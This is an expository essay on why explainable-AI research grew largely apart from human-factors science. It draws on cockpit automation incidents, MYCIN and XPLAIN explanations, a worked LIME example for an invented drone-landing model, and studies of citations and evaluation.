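# Why explainable AI research developed largely apart from human-factors science

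## Human factors, explainable AI and the question they share

Human factors, or ergonomics, is the science of how people perform with machines and how to design machines that fit them. Much of its early work was in aviation in the 1940s, when psychologists such as Paul Fitts traced pilots' errors to cockpit design. Explainable AI (XAI) is research on making the decisions or workings of AI systems, chiefly machine-learned ones, understandable to people. It grew quickly from the mid-2010s. Both fields deal with people who depend on a machine but can't see how it reaches its results, yet the two developed largely apart.

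An incident from around 1990 illustrates what human-factors researchers were studying by then. A Boeing 737-300 stayed level when it reached the point where its descent was due to begin, even though the autopilot, automatic throttles and vertical navigation mode were all on. Air traffic control had earlier told the crew to cruise at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the pilots had not changed the figure in the flight computer. By the time they worked this out, the aircraft had passed its descent point and slowed from 280 knots to 190. When they started the descent themselves, the computer took the aircraft down at 6,000 feet a minute to regain its calculated path. That set off an alert at air traffic control and brought the speed up to the maximum limit.

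This incident comes from a survey of 737-300 pilots at one airline, reported in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993). Only 135 of 887 pilots replied, too few to establish how common such events were, but nine reports described the same failure to begin descending. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) later listed the questions pilots asked when they discussed such incidents: "What is it doing now?", "Why did it do this?", "How did I get into this mode?" and "What will it do next?"

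### People as supervisors

The crew of the 737 was supervising a computer that flew the aircraft, which human-factors researchers call supervisory control. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe it as a process in which a person intermittently gives commands to a computer and receives feedback from it, while the computer connects to the task itself. Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer most closely associated with the idea, took the term from the way a supervisor deals with human subordinates. *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019) quotes him on this.

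Sheridan's framework has five functions: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. Researchers still use them. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), for example, applies them to software developers who supervise AI coding agents. An ordinary flight involves all five. The crew plans when it chooses a route and a cruising altitude. It teaches when it types the route into the flight computer as a series of targets, which pilots call programming. It monitors by checking the map display and the small labels that show which automatic modes are on. It intervenes when a pilot dials in a new heading because air traffic control has asked for a sudden turn. It learns afterwards, for example when pilots warn one another about a feature that surprised them. Intervening often leads back to teaching, because the supervisor has to give new instructions, and the supervisor uses what they learn in the next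 plan.

*Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) has a longer list, which adds discovering that the automation has failed or finished its task as a function between monitoring and intervening. This function deserves a separate place because a supervisor who cannot tell what the automation is set to do will have trouble telling that it has gone wrong, and the 737 crew lost time at this step.

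Cognitive engineering studies how people think in this kind of work, treating people and machines as one system. Norman coined the term in *Cognitive Engineering* for a kind of applied cognitive science, which he distinguished from human factors. In practice it became a branch of human factors, because the people who took it up worked on the same cockpits and control rooms. Among them, Sarter and Woods wanted studies to use experienced practitioners and realistic tasks, because simple laboratory problems may leave out the parts of the work that cause trouble.

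### Why capable automation still surprised people

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic account of why the supervisor's job is so hard in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper begins with a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, often including the emergencies. The skills needed to take over fade from lack of use. The operator must also monitor the system, but laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

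Bainbridge's point about checking decisions bears most directly on machine learning. A company installs a computer because it decides better than a person can, and then asks a person to make sure that it decides correctly. The person cannot follow the rules in real time, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to accept or reject the computer's. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She wrote that if the operator must monitor the details, the computer has to use methods and criteria that the operator can understand, and work at a rate the operator can follow, even if another method would be technically more efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees cannot trace the decision back to the step where the disagreement begins. She argued from earlier studies and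 reported no experiment of her own, but she described the problem of opaque models decades before deep learning made it pressing.

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that the harm comes from poor feedback rather than from automation itself. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limits, and by then it was too late for the crew to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the pilots recovered it. On another flight, the autopilot corrected for a growing fuel imbalance by gradually turning the control wheel. No one noticed that the wheel had turned until the second officer remarked on an odd fuel tank reading, caused by a large leak.

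In a thought experiment, Norman imagined that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have mentioned having to correct more and more. Human partners can be silent too, however. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated. The first officer did not realise, because this captain hardly ever answered him anyway. Because no automation was involved, the case helped Norman separate the lack of feedback from the presence of a machine. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to provide good feedback. The usual attempt was to add alarms, each with its own threshold, and he thought their spread had made matters worse.

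Sarter and Woods studied a more specific failure, mode confusion. A mode is a setting that changes what a machine does with the same input, and a mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken in another. Early research on such errors dealt with word processors and similar devices, which act only when the user does something. A flight computer can also change mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or to keep it within safe limits. A pilot can therefore lose track of the mode without touching anything.

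Their account of the 1990 airliner crash at Bangalore shows how a single selection can change an aircraft's mode without the crew noticing. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had entered before. The selection also switched on a mode called OPEN DESCENT, which it would not have done outside that range. The engines went to idle, and the computer held the chosen speed by descending steeply. The crew didn't discover what had happened until ten seconds before impact.

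Sarter and Woods tested how well twenty pilots understood their automation by having them fly a simulated mission that included an aborted takeoff. Sixty-five percent did not know that the automatic throttle was controlling the thrust, so they did not switch it off. Four handled the automation entirely correctly, but one of them said he had followed standard procedure without understanding what was going on. Some of the pilots who failed could describe the mode settings accurately in the debriefing, so they had the knowledge but could not apply it in time. A good explanation of how a system works may therefore not be enough.

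In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which the automation did something unexpected. Between 19% and 86% of the answers were complete and correct, depending on the event. So even trained professionals had gaps in their mental models, the internal pictures people use to predict what a system will do.

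### Observability

Researchers in this tradition concluded that the machine's activity had to be easier to see. They use the term observability for how well an operator can see, while an automated agent works, what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Woods and Sarter define the term more technically, by "the cognitive work needed to extract meaning from available data", with less work meaning higher observability. They insist that observability requires more than the presence of data. In Norman's fuel leak, the whole crew could see the control wheel turning, but they learned nothing from it until they had another reason to look. Woods and Sarter consider a display good if it helps people notice more than they were looking for.

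More data can even make things worse. In Cummings and colleagues' account of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve stuck open, and no instrument showed the operators that it was open. They received hundreds of alarms in a very short time, settled on several wrong hypotheses and ignored some of the information that did not fit.

Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, turned these lessons into requirements for automated agents in general. One of the ten is that agents must make their status and intentions obvious to the people who work with them, including their targets, capacities and upcoming actions. This went against the common design advice that good automation should be barely noticeable. Klein and colleagues also noted that an agent that keeps adjusting to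 its user may become harder for that user to predict.

Operators need to see what a machine is doing and to redirect it smoothly when something looks wrong. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, call these observability and directability, and argue that designers must build in both from the beginning. An operator who can see a mistake in the machine's reasoning but can change its course only by taking over by hand has not gained much.

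### Explainable AI

XAI researchers approached the problem starting from the model. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes it from the viewpoint of managers who rely on data analysis. The managers can understand a simple statistical model such as logistic regression, which weighs a set of factors to estimate a probability, and can justify its results to shareholders and regulators. They cannot do this with a deep neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of learned numerical weights.

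A bank that uses a model to decide on loans has two broad ways to make the decisions understandable. It can choose an interpretable model, one simple or structured enough for people to follow directly, such as a short list of rules with points for income and missed payments. A clerk could work through the list by hand and get the same answer. Or the bank can keep its neural network and add a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for the output afterwards, without changing the model. Such a method might alter the application slightly many times, record how the network's answer changes, and report that two missed payments counted most against the applicant. LIME, a well-known method from 2016, works roughly this way.

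If the bank uses the list of rules, the explanation is the decision procedure itself. A post-hoc explanation only approximates the network's hidden procedure and can be wrong about it even when it sounds sensible, but the bank can keep any extra accuracy the network offers. Bainbridge's demand for methods that the operator can follow was in effect an early argument for interpretable models, and she accepted that efficiency might suffer.

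### The overlap, and what is odd about it

The operator's questions and those of someone who receives a model's output line up fairly well.

| Supervising automation | Receiving a model's output |
|---|---|
| What is it doing now? | What did the model conclude, and from which inputs? |
| Why did it do this? | Why this output and not another? |
| What will it do next? | How would it treat a different case, and where is it likely to fail? |
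| How do I get it to do what I want? | When should I overrule it, and how can someone correct it? |

Sanneman and Shah (2022) later built on this correspondence in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*. Situation awareness is a human-factors term for a person's perception of what is happening, comprehension of it and projection of what comes next. They used these three levels to work out what information an explanation of an AI system should give. Sheridan had made a related connection in *Automation*, a short undated statement that lists understandability and "explication of intention" among the elements of trust in a machine.

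The match is not perfect. A pilot asks about a process that is still running and may need the answer within seconds, whereas much XAI research concerns a single output that the model has already produced. Errors can also be harder to detect in lending. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that Sheridan built his framework for physical systems with clear ground truth. An aircraft's failure to descend eventually becomes apparent, but a wrongly refused loan may never come to light, because the bank does not learn whether the applicant would have repaid. Some cockpit findings will therefore not apply directly, though the loan officer seems to need at least as much help detecting errors as the pilot does.

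Two neighbouring fields are easy to confuse with human factors. Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the computing field that studies how people use interactive systems and how to design them. It overlaps with human factors but has its own venues and methods, and the early work on mode errors in word processors belongs to HCI. The psychology of explanation studies how people produce, understand and judge explanations, often in learning and teaching, and need not involve a machine. Mueller and colleagues list it separately from human factors in their review. An XAI paper may draw on psychologists' theories of explanation, or present a carefully designed user interface, and still make no use of what is known about operators.

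By the time XAI took off, human-factors researchers had spent more than thirty years studying people who supervise machines they cannot fully understand. They had accident reports, simulator studies and a vocabulary for what goes wrong. Most XAI researchers did not start from this work, though it would have been a natural place to begin. The separation was only partial. Gary Klein and Robert Hoffman, who helped set out the ten challenges of 2004, also co-wrote the 2019 review for the XAI program of DARPA, the American defence research agency. Some XAI researchers, including LIME's inventors, tested their methods on people from the start. It is puzzling that so little of the older work reached most XAI research when some of the people who had done it were also working on XAI.

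## What counted as an explanation, from expert systems to machine learning

AI researchers worked on explanation long before deep learning. In the 1970s they wanted a program to explain its reasoning during a consultation, which is fairly close to what an operator wants from automation. By the mid-2010s explanations were more often post-hoc, given as a list of weights or a coloured image.

### MYCIN's rule traces

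Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them. It was an expert system, a program that holds specialists' knowledge as explicit rules. One rule identified an organism as Neisseria if it was round and a standard laboratory stain showed it to be gram-negative. The rule had a certainty of 0.8 because the conclusion did not always hold. To identify an organism, MYCIN reasoned backwards from the rules that could settle the question, treating each unknown condition in them as a new goal to resolve through further rules or the physician's answers.

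In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) reproduce a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category, and lists what it has already established about the stain, the organism's shape and its need for oxygen. It then prints the rule it is trying to apply: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes E. coli. When the physician types WHY again, MYCIN gives the next goal up, determining the organism's identity, and the rule that connects the two goals. The physician then types HOW to ask about the oxygen finding, and MYCIN cites rule 27 and its certainties. When the physician finally uses HOW to ask about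 the stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the physician had answered.

MYCIN could do this because it recorded the consultation as a tree. Each point in the tree held a goal, the rules the program had tried for it, and whether they had succeeded. WHY moved up the tree and HOW moved down. The programmers had composed all the rules from a library of 60 basic functions, each with an English template, so MYCIN could turn any rule into a readable sentence. The physician therefore saw the rule MYCIN was actually using, whereas a post-hoc explanation of a neural network may not reflect how the network produced its output.

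Scott and colleagues wanted an explanation facility to handle nine kinds of question. Several concern the past, such as why the program did not use a certain fact. Others concern what the system is doing at the moment and how it will find out something it does not yet know, which are close to the pilots' "What is it doing now?" and "What will it do next?" Scott and colleagues gave the questions that arise during a consultation their own component, the "reasoning status checker". Physicians using MYCIN had a great advantage over pilots, because the program stopped at every question and waited, so they could take as long as they needed to read the answer.

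### Why a trace was not enough

William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN since 1975, tried to use its rules to teach medical students. His tutoring program, GUIDON, was meant to teach them the experts' knowledge using the explanations MYCIN already produced. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) reports that those explanations were surprisingly little help to students.

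Clancey's best-known example is a rule against prescribing tetracycline to a patient under eight. A trace can show that MYCIN applied the rule, but nothing in the program represents the reason for it. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the child's teeth, and people don't want black teeth. MYCIN could give the right advice without either fact. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he had noticed the difficulty by April 1975, when he wrote an essay asking why this simple rule was so hard to understand.

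Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into support, structure and strategy. His main example is a rule that links steroids to meningitis caused by E. coli and similar bacteria. The rule's support is the causal argument that steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. Its structure is the classification of steroids among the conditions that compromise a patient's defences. Its strategy is the plan that leads a physician to consider such conditions, which is to look for anything that widens the range of possible causes. MYCIN's developers used all of this knowledge when they wrote the rule but did not record it.

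The lack of strategy made some true answers useless. A student might ask why MYCIN raised the possibility of alcoholism before it asked about steroids. The answer was that MYCIN tried rules in numerical order, and the alcoholism rule was number 535 while the steroids rule was number 543. The numbers reflected only the order in which people had entered the rules. A rule's wording could also mislead. One rule required that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition kept the program from asking whether a child drank, but a trace printed both conditions as if they were the same kind of evidence.

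It was not obvious how much explanation to add. Physicians often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, or worked out a reason so slowly that they clearly had not been using it. Causal explanations also have no natural stopping point, and the one for tetracycline soon leads to the chemistry of bonding. Clancey concluded that an explanation must connect with something the learner already understands, so its proper depth depends on the learner. He wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a general account of infection. For alcoholism, it explained that organisms from the mouth and throat can enter the lungs and that the patient is less able to resist them. In NEOMYCIN, a reworking of MYCIN, he separated the diagnostic procedure from the medical facts so that a tutor could describe the procedure and apply it to other subjects.

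William Swartout found a similar gap in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose useful dose is close to a poisonous one. In the spring of 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he tried to answer himself. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) describes three kinds of question from these informal trials. Some users asked how the program calculated a figure. Others asked why it recommended something, such as temporarily reducing the dose. The rest were unsure what the program meant. One user, for example, could not tell whether "stable" kidney function included function that was steadily abnormal.

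The existing program could answer only questions about its method, which it did by translating its code into English. Asked how it checked for high blood calcium, it would print that it set a reduction factor to 0.75 and added the condition to its list of reasons. Some of this was bookkeeping of no interest to a physician. The program also couldn't explain that high calcium makes a dangerous heart rhythm more likely. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) compares such a system to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmer had known the medical reason, but the program didn't need it in the code to work.

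His remedy was to have a computer write the advice program and record why it wrote each step. The system, XPLAIN, started with a domain model and a set of domain principles. The domain model held facts about cause and effect, such as that low potassium and digitalis can disturb the heart's rhythm in the same way. The domain principles were general methods, such as reducing a drug's dose if the patient has a condition that adds to the drug's dangerous effects. XPLAIN found that low potassium was such a condition for digitalis and wrote the corresponding step into the program. When the finished program requested the patient's potassium level and the physician typed "why?", XPLAIN used the principle and facts behind that step to explain that low potassium and digitalis could both lead to ventricular fibrillation, so it would lower the dose if potassium was low. If the physician then asked why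 it needed the calcium level, XPLAIN gave a shorter answer that pointed out the similarity to potassium.

This improved on the trace because the explanation gave the reason for the step and still matched the code. As evidence, Swartout compared the printed explanations with the old ones, but he did not test whether physicians made better decisions with the new ones. XPLAIN also did not help the user who was puzzled by the word "stable". Answering that user requires some idea of how the person understands the question, which neither the causal facts nor the record of the programming contains.

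### The technician and the expert system

Clancey and Swartout improved the explanations a program could give for its advice. Around the same time, cognitive engineers began to ask what work an expert system left to its user. David Woods, then at the Westinghouse research centre, raised this question with AI researchers in *AI Magazine* in 1985.

In *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods imagines a typical computer consultant. The user starts a session, and the machine decides which data it needs and requests them one by one. It then offers a solution, perhaps with an explanation, and the user accepts or rejects it. Woods argues that the designers had in effect used the person as an interface between the machine and the world. The person had to gather data and filter out bad solutions, but the design gave little help with the filtering. Designers who noticed that people were ignoring the advice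 tended to treat this as a problem of user acceptance. They added explanations or convenient extra functions to win people over, when the trouble might lie in the division of labour itself.

Like Bainbridge, Woods worried that people would lose the skill they needed to recognise a wrong answer. He also raised the problem of responsibility. The person remains answerable for the outcome and may in principle overrule the machine. In practice, the person may accept everything if the consequences of wrongly overruling it would be too serious, or may find grounds to reject everything. He quoted an account of circuit-design software that left the engineer to fix the last five unfinished wires. The engineer did not know why the program had placed the other parts where it had, and so had to rethink the problem from the beginning.

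Woods instead proposed treating the person and the machine as one system and judging it by their joint performance, which changes what an explanation is for. He drew on studies of people who went to human advisers for help with a university computer. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for specific facts, thought for a while and announced a solution, often to a problem slightly different from the one the person had. In the better sessions, the two shared control and worked out together what the problem was. Woods used these findings to list questions a good adviser must be able to answer, including what would happen if the person did something, what side effects it would have and how to prevent an unwanted result, none of which can be answered from a trace of how the adviser reached a recommendation.

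He acknowledged that some AI researchers had already addressed the point by building programs that criticised a physician's plan instead of producing their own. One of the papers he cited for this was co-written by Edward Shortliffe, MYCIN's main creator. He also left readers to decide how well his imaginary consultant represented real ones.

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, observed technicians with different amounts of experience using an expert system to diagnose faults in electromechanical equipment. The system followed the usual design: it told the technician what to observe or measure and used the results to work towards a diagnosis, which left the technician as a passive data gatherer.

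The technicians could not solve the problems by staying in that role. The system's builders had not foreseen some situations. Its instructions were often incomplete, so a technician had to know the equipment well enough to work out what a request meant and judge whether special conditions made a reading misleading. A mistaken entry could lead the system to pursue the wrong diagnosis, and the technician then had to notice and redirect it. Technicians who followed the direction of the diagnosis and formed their own ideas about the fault did better than those who simply answered the system's questions. Roth and colleagues studied one expert system and one kind of equipment, so the study does not establish how often such breakdowns happen elsewhere. But it does show how a system with sound rules can still fail in use, because diagnosis also involves work that the rules don't cover.

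A rule trace would have helped these technicians somewhat by showing which hypothesis lay behind a request for a measurement, but it would not have shown them that they had misread an instruction or that the fault was beyond what the system could diagnose. Cognitive engineers later studied such systems elsewhere. *Making intelligent systems team players*, a NASA report, examines the agency's own fault-management systems for lessons on how to design such systems and their displays.

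### Explanations computed from a model

Unlike an expert system, a neural network contains no human-written rules to translate into English, and a full record of its calculation would be a very long list of multiplications. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha also judged that the older explanation work had fallen short of what users needed, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. After a deep network won the main image-recognition contest of 2012 by a wide margin, researchers looked for ways to calculate an explanation from the model's behaviour.

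For images, the result was often a saliency map, which highlights the regions that most affected the model's output. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, calculated how much the score for a label, such as "dog", would change if each pixel changed very slightly, and drew the most influential pixels brightest. Another approach covers up one part of the image at a time. If the score drops sharply when the dog's head is hidden, the map highlights the head. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, compare this method to a scientific experiment in which only one thing varies. A saliency map shows where the important pixels are, but not how the model used them.

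LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, applies the same idea to text and tables as well as images. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, introduced it. To explain a prediction, for them, meant to present words or pictures that help a person understand how the parts of an input relate to the model's output. Their method replaces a complicated model with a simple one that behaves similarly in the neighbourhood of a single case. It chooses the simple model by minimising two quantities together:

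ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the case to explain, f is the original model, and G is a family of simple models, usually linear ones that multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. The symbol πₓ stands for a rule that gives more importance to variations that resemble x. L measures how badly the simple model g reproduces f's outputs on those variations, so a low value means high local fidelity. Ω is a penalty for complexity, which might forbid an explanation with more than ten words in it. The measure of misfit is a weighted sum of squared errors:

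L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · [ f(z) − g(z′) ]²

In this sum, z is a varied copy of the case, and z′ records only which parts of the case are still present in that copy. The parts are words in a text and patches of similar pixels in an image. LIME creates many copies by removing parts at random, runs each through the original model, f, and weights it by its similarity to the case. It then selects the few parts that matter most, fits a linear model to them and presents that model's weights as the explanation. LIME works with any model because it needs only the outputs of f, not its internal workings.

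### A drone that should not land

An invented case illustrates these weights. One operator supervises several survey drones, and a model scores each landing between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 triggers an instruction to the operator to abort. One drone scores 0.91. Gusts are at 12 metres a second instead of the usual 4, the downward camera gives a high obstacle score, and the drone has drifted sideways more than usual.

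LIME explains the score by varying the inputs. In this example, it removes an input by replacing its reading with the usual value. Three inputs allow only eight combinations, so random sampling is unnecessary. Each replacement halves the combination's importance.

| Gusts | Obstacle score | Drift | Model's score | Importance | Simple model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| measured | measured | measured | 0.91 | 1 | 0.92 |
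| usual | measured | measured | 0.46 | 1/2 | 0.44 |
| measured | usual | measured | 0.73 | 1/2 | 0.71 |
| measured | measured | usual | 0.82 | 1/2 | 0.83 |
| usual | usual | measured | 0.19 | 1/4 | 0.23 |
| usual | measured | usual | 0.37 | 1/4 | 0.35 |
| measured | usual | usual | 0.64 | 1/4 | 0.62 |
| usual | usual | usual | 0.10 | 1/8 | 0.14 |

The best-fitting linear model starts from 0.14 and adds 0.48 if the gusts are as measured, 0.21 for the obstacle score and 0.09 for the drift. The operator would see the last three numbers, probably as bars of different lengths. The fit is close, with a weighted error of about 0.0014. If the designers limited explanations to two inputs, LIME would drop the drift, and the error would rise to about 0.0074. The complexity penalty determines whether the shorter explanation is worth the larger error.

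The numbers also depend on how wide a neighbourhood the designers choose. The weight for gusts would be about 0.50 if LIME counted all eight combinations equally, and would approach 0.45 if it counted only the most similar ones. The difference hardly matters here, but it can be large for a model whose output changes abruptly. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, warn that explainers which work with any model have many such settings, and that poor choices can produce explanations that misrepresent the model.

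The weights show how much each of these readings, compared with its usual value, pushed the model's score towards aborting. Beyond that, they only roughly indicate what the model would have recommended if one reading had been ordinary. With the usual gusts, the simple model's score falls to 0.44, so the original model would probably have let the drone land, and the table confirms this.

The operator still doesn't know what the drone will do next. After an abort, it might hover, climb and try again, or fly back to its starting point, perhaps through another drone's path. The operator also can't tell from the weights how much time is left to intervene. If the drone is six metres up, sinks at one metre a second and can no longer abort below two metres, the operator has four seconds, including the time spent reading the explanation.

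LIME's explanation also leaves out the state of the sensors. If the wind sensor has stuck at 12 metres a second on a calm day, LIME produces the same weights as it would if the reading were correct, and they may make a false reading look like a good reason. The explanation leaves out the model's known limits as well. If its developers trained the model only on landings in winds below 10 metres a second, its advice at 12 is a guess. An operator who knew this would treat the score quite differently, but neither the score nor the weights show it.

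A closer fit would not supply any of this information. LIME's objective includes only the model, the case and some variations of the case, whereas the drone's plan is in its flight controller, the time left depends on its height and speed, and the limits are in the developers' records. Clancey's complaint about the tetracycline rule also applies, because the operator cannot learn from a weight of 0.48 for gusts why they are dangerous near the ground, just as MYCIN's users could not learn from its rule how tetracycline affects teeth. MYCIN could at least show its current goal during a consultation, while LIME can only explain an output after the model has produced it.

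### How researchers tested the explanations

LIME's inventors designed it for a different user, one with time to decide whether to trust a prediction or use a model. They tested it for that purpose, partly in experiments without human participants. In one, they trained models on book and DVD reviews and limited each model to ten words for any one prediction. They therefore knew which words an explanation should contain, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them.

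To test LIME with people, Ribeiro and colleagues trained two programs to tell texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. One did better on the standard test data, but only because it relied on irrelevant clues such as words in the message headers. The researchers asked 100 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, which program would do better on ordinary web pages. The workers saw explanations for a handful of examples, chosen by a companion method to cover each program's behaviour broadly. With LIME's explanations, 89% chose correctly, compared with 80% with a simpler method of finding important words.

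Another test used a deliberately bad model. The researchers trained it to tell wolves from huskies with pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students said they trusted the model. After all 27 saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, only three did, and the number who named snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the extra thought. Still, the difference is large, and it is good evidence that feature weights can help people notice that a model relies on the wrong thing.

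In all of these tests, people judged finished predictions at their own pace. Nobody had to supervise a running system or step in before a deadline, so the results don't show how much LIME would help someone like the drone operator.

It was unclear what the tests should measure. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2016) objected that researchers called their models interpretable as if everyone knew what the word meant, although they used it for different properties and wanted interpretability for different reasons. Some meant that a person could work through the whole model by hand, others that each of its parts made sense separately, and others that they understood how the training procedure behaved. Still others meant that they could produce an explanation afterwards, which requires none of these properties. A model can also have one property and lack another. People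 usually regard linear models as interpretable, but one with thousands of obscure inputs may be harder to follow than a small neural network. Lipton also warned that an explanation people find convincing may be misleading.

Researchers still had not agreed five years later. Sokol and Flach list 17 terms that researchers often use interchangeably without defining them. One of them, "observability", already had a definite meaning in human factors.

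Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that many researchers relied on knowing interpretability when they saw it. They defined it as the ability to explain something, or present it, in terms a human can understand, and proposed three levels of evaluation:

- **Application-grounded** evaluation has people do the real task, or something very close to it. For a diagnostic model this means physicians who make diagnoses.
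- **Human-grounded** evaluation has people do a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, or predict the model's output for a given input.
- **Functionally grounded** evaluation involves no people and uses a computed measure instead, such as the number of rules in a model.

Each level costs less than the one before it and gives weaker evidence about real use. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered functionally grounded evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that a type of model was understandable, or when such experiments would be unethical. They noted that application-grounded testing was already normal in human-computer interaction. On their scale, LIME's word-recovery experiment is functionally grounded and the snow test is human-grounded.

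In an application-grounded test for the drone, trained operators would monitor several simulated aircraft. Only some of the operators would see LIME's weights, and a faulty wind sensor would cause a few of the aborts. The experimenters would count how often each group intervened correctly and in time. Sarter and Woods had tested pilots in much the same way.

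## How far apart the two literatures were

The claim that XAI developed apart from human factors can mean four things. XAI researchers may not have cited human-factors papers. They may have cited these papers without using their theories, as when a paper mentions Bainbridge in its introduction and then presents a saliency map designed without considering an operator. They may not have tested their explanations on people. Or researchers from the two fields may not have worked together.

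A paper can be distant in one of these ways and close in another. The LIME paper reported several experiments with people but did not build on existing research into how people explain things. Findings about the gap therefore depend on what each study measured. Researchers have counted citations, user tests and joint authorship, but they mostly compared XAI with psychology or HCI, and human factors is hard to pick out in their figures.

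### A workshop's reading list

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, suspected that AI researchers were making little use of what researchers in other sciences knew about explanation. They took their sample from the 23 related papers listed, as of 16 May 2017, on the website of a workshop on explainable AI at IJCAI, a large AI conference. The organisers had asked people to suggest papers for the list. Miller and colleagues had not suggested any, so they could not have biased the sample towards their own argument.

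They left out Tania Lombrozo's survey of psychological research on explanation because it belonged to the work they wanted AI researchers to read. They also left out five other papers that they judged to be off topic. The remaining 17 were mixed and included both LIME and a 1991 paper on expert systems by Swartout and two colleagues.

Miller and colleagues gave each paper two scores. For "data driven", a paper scored 1 if it cited research, based on experiments with people, on how people explain things or attribute causes. It scored 2 if it also described an algorithm, derived from such research, for generating explanations. For "validation", a paper scored 1 if its own evaluation used data from studies of human behaviour. The scan did not measure collaboration.

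Four of the 17 papers cited relevant social science, and one more built on it. Eleven did neither. Miller and colleagues were unsure about the last one because they could not find a work it cited. Three papers had no method to evaluate, and of the other 14, four used human data. Combining the scores for each paper gives this table:

| | Tested with human data | Not tested with human data | No method to evaluate |
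|---|---|---|---|
| Cited or built on research into explanation | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Did neither | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Unclear | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No paper both drew on the research and tested with people, but this could easily be chance. Thirteen papers have a clear score on both counts, and if citing and testing were unrelated, the chance that none of them did both would still be about 29%. The table does show that counting citations is no substitute for counting experiments. LIME, for example, is one of the four papers in the second row that used human data. Miller and colleagues praised it and wrote that its inventors had built their own understanding of how people evaluate explanations through a series of experiments. They doubted that many other researchers could do the same, and thought existing social science was a sound place for those researchers to start.

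The highest score any paper received was 2, and only one paper received it. That paper was a survey of explanation in case-based reasoning, a method that solves new problems by adapting solutions to old ones, rather than a report on a new system built on social science and then tested.

Miller and colleagues called their scan lightweight and merely illustrative. Their scoring rule also counted only research on explanation, even though they had named human factors among the fields whose influence they were looking for. A paper that cited Bainbridge on monitoring, or Sarter and Woods on mode errors, would have scored zero. The scan is evidence that the papers drew little on the psychology of explanation, but it does not show how much they drew on research about automation.

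The 23 papers came from the workshop's reading list. Four of those on topic had used human data, as had one of the five that Miller and colleagues set aside. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) misreport this in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, writing that the papers had appeared at the workshop and that none included any empirical testing.

### A map of citations

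In *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*, Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018) studied citations on a much larger scale to find out what their own field, HCI, could contribute. They started from 289 core papers on explanations and explainable systems and collected 12,412 papers that cited them. They then used software to plot all the papers as points, placing two groups closer together when many later papers cited core papers from both. A wide gap between two clusters means that few authors drew on both.

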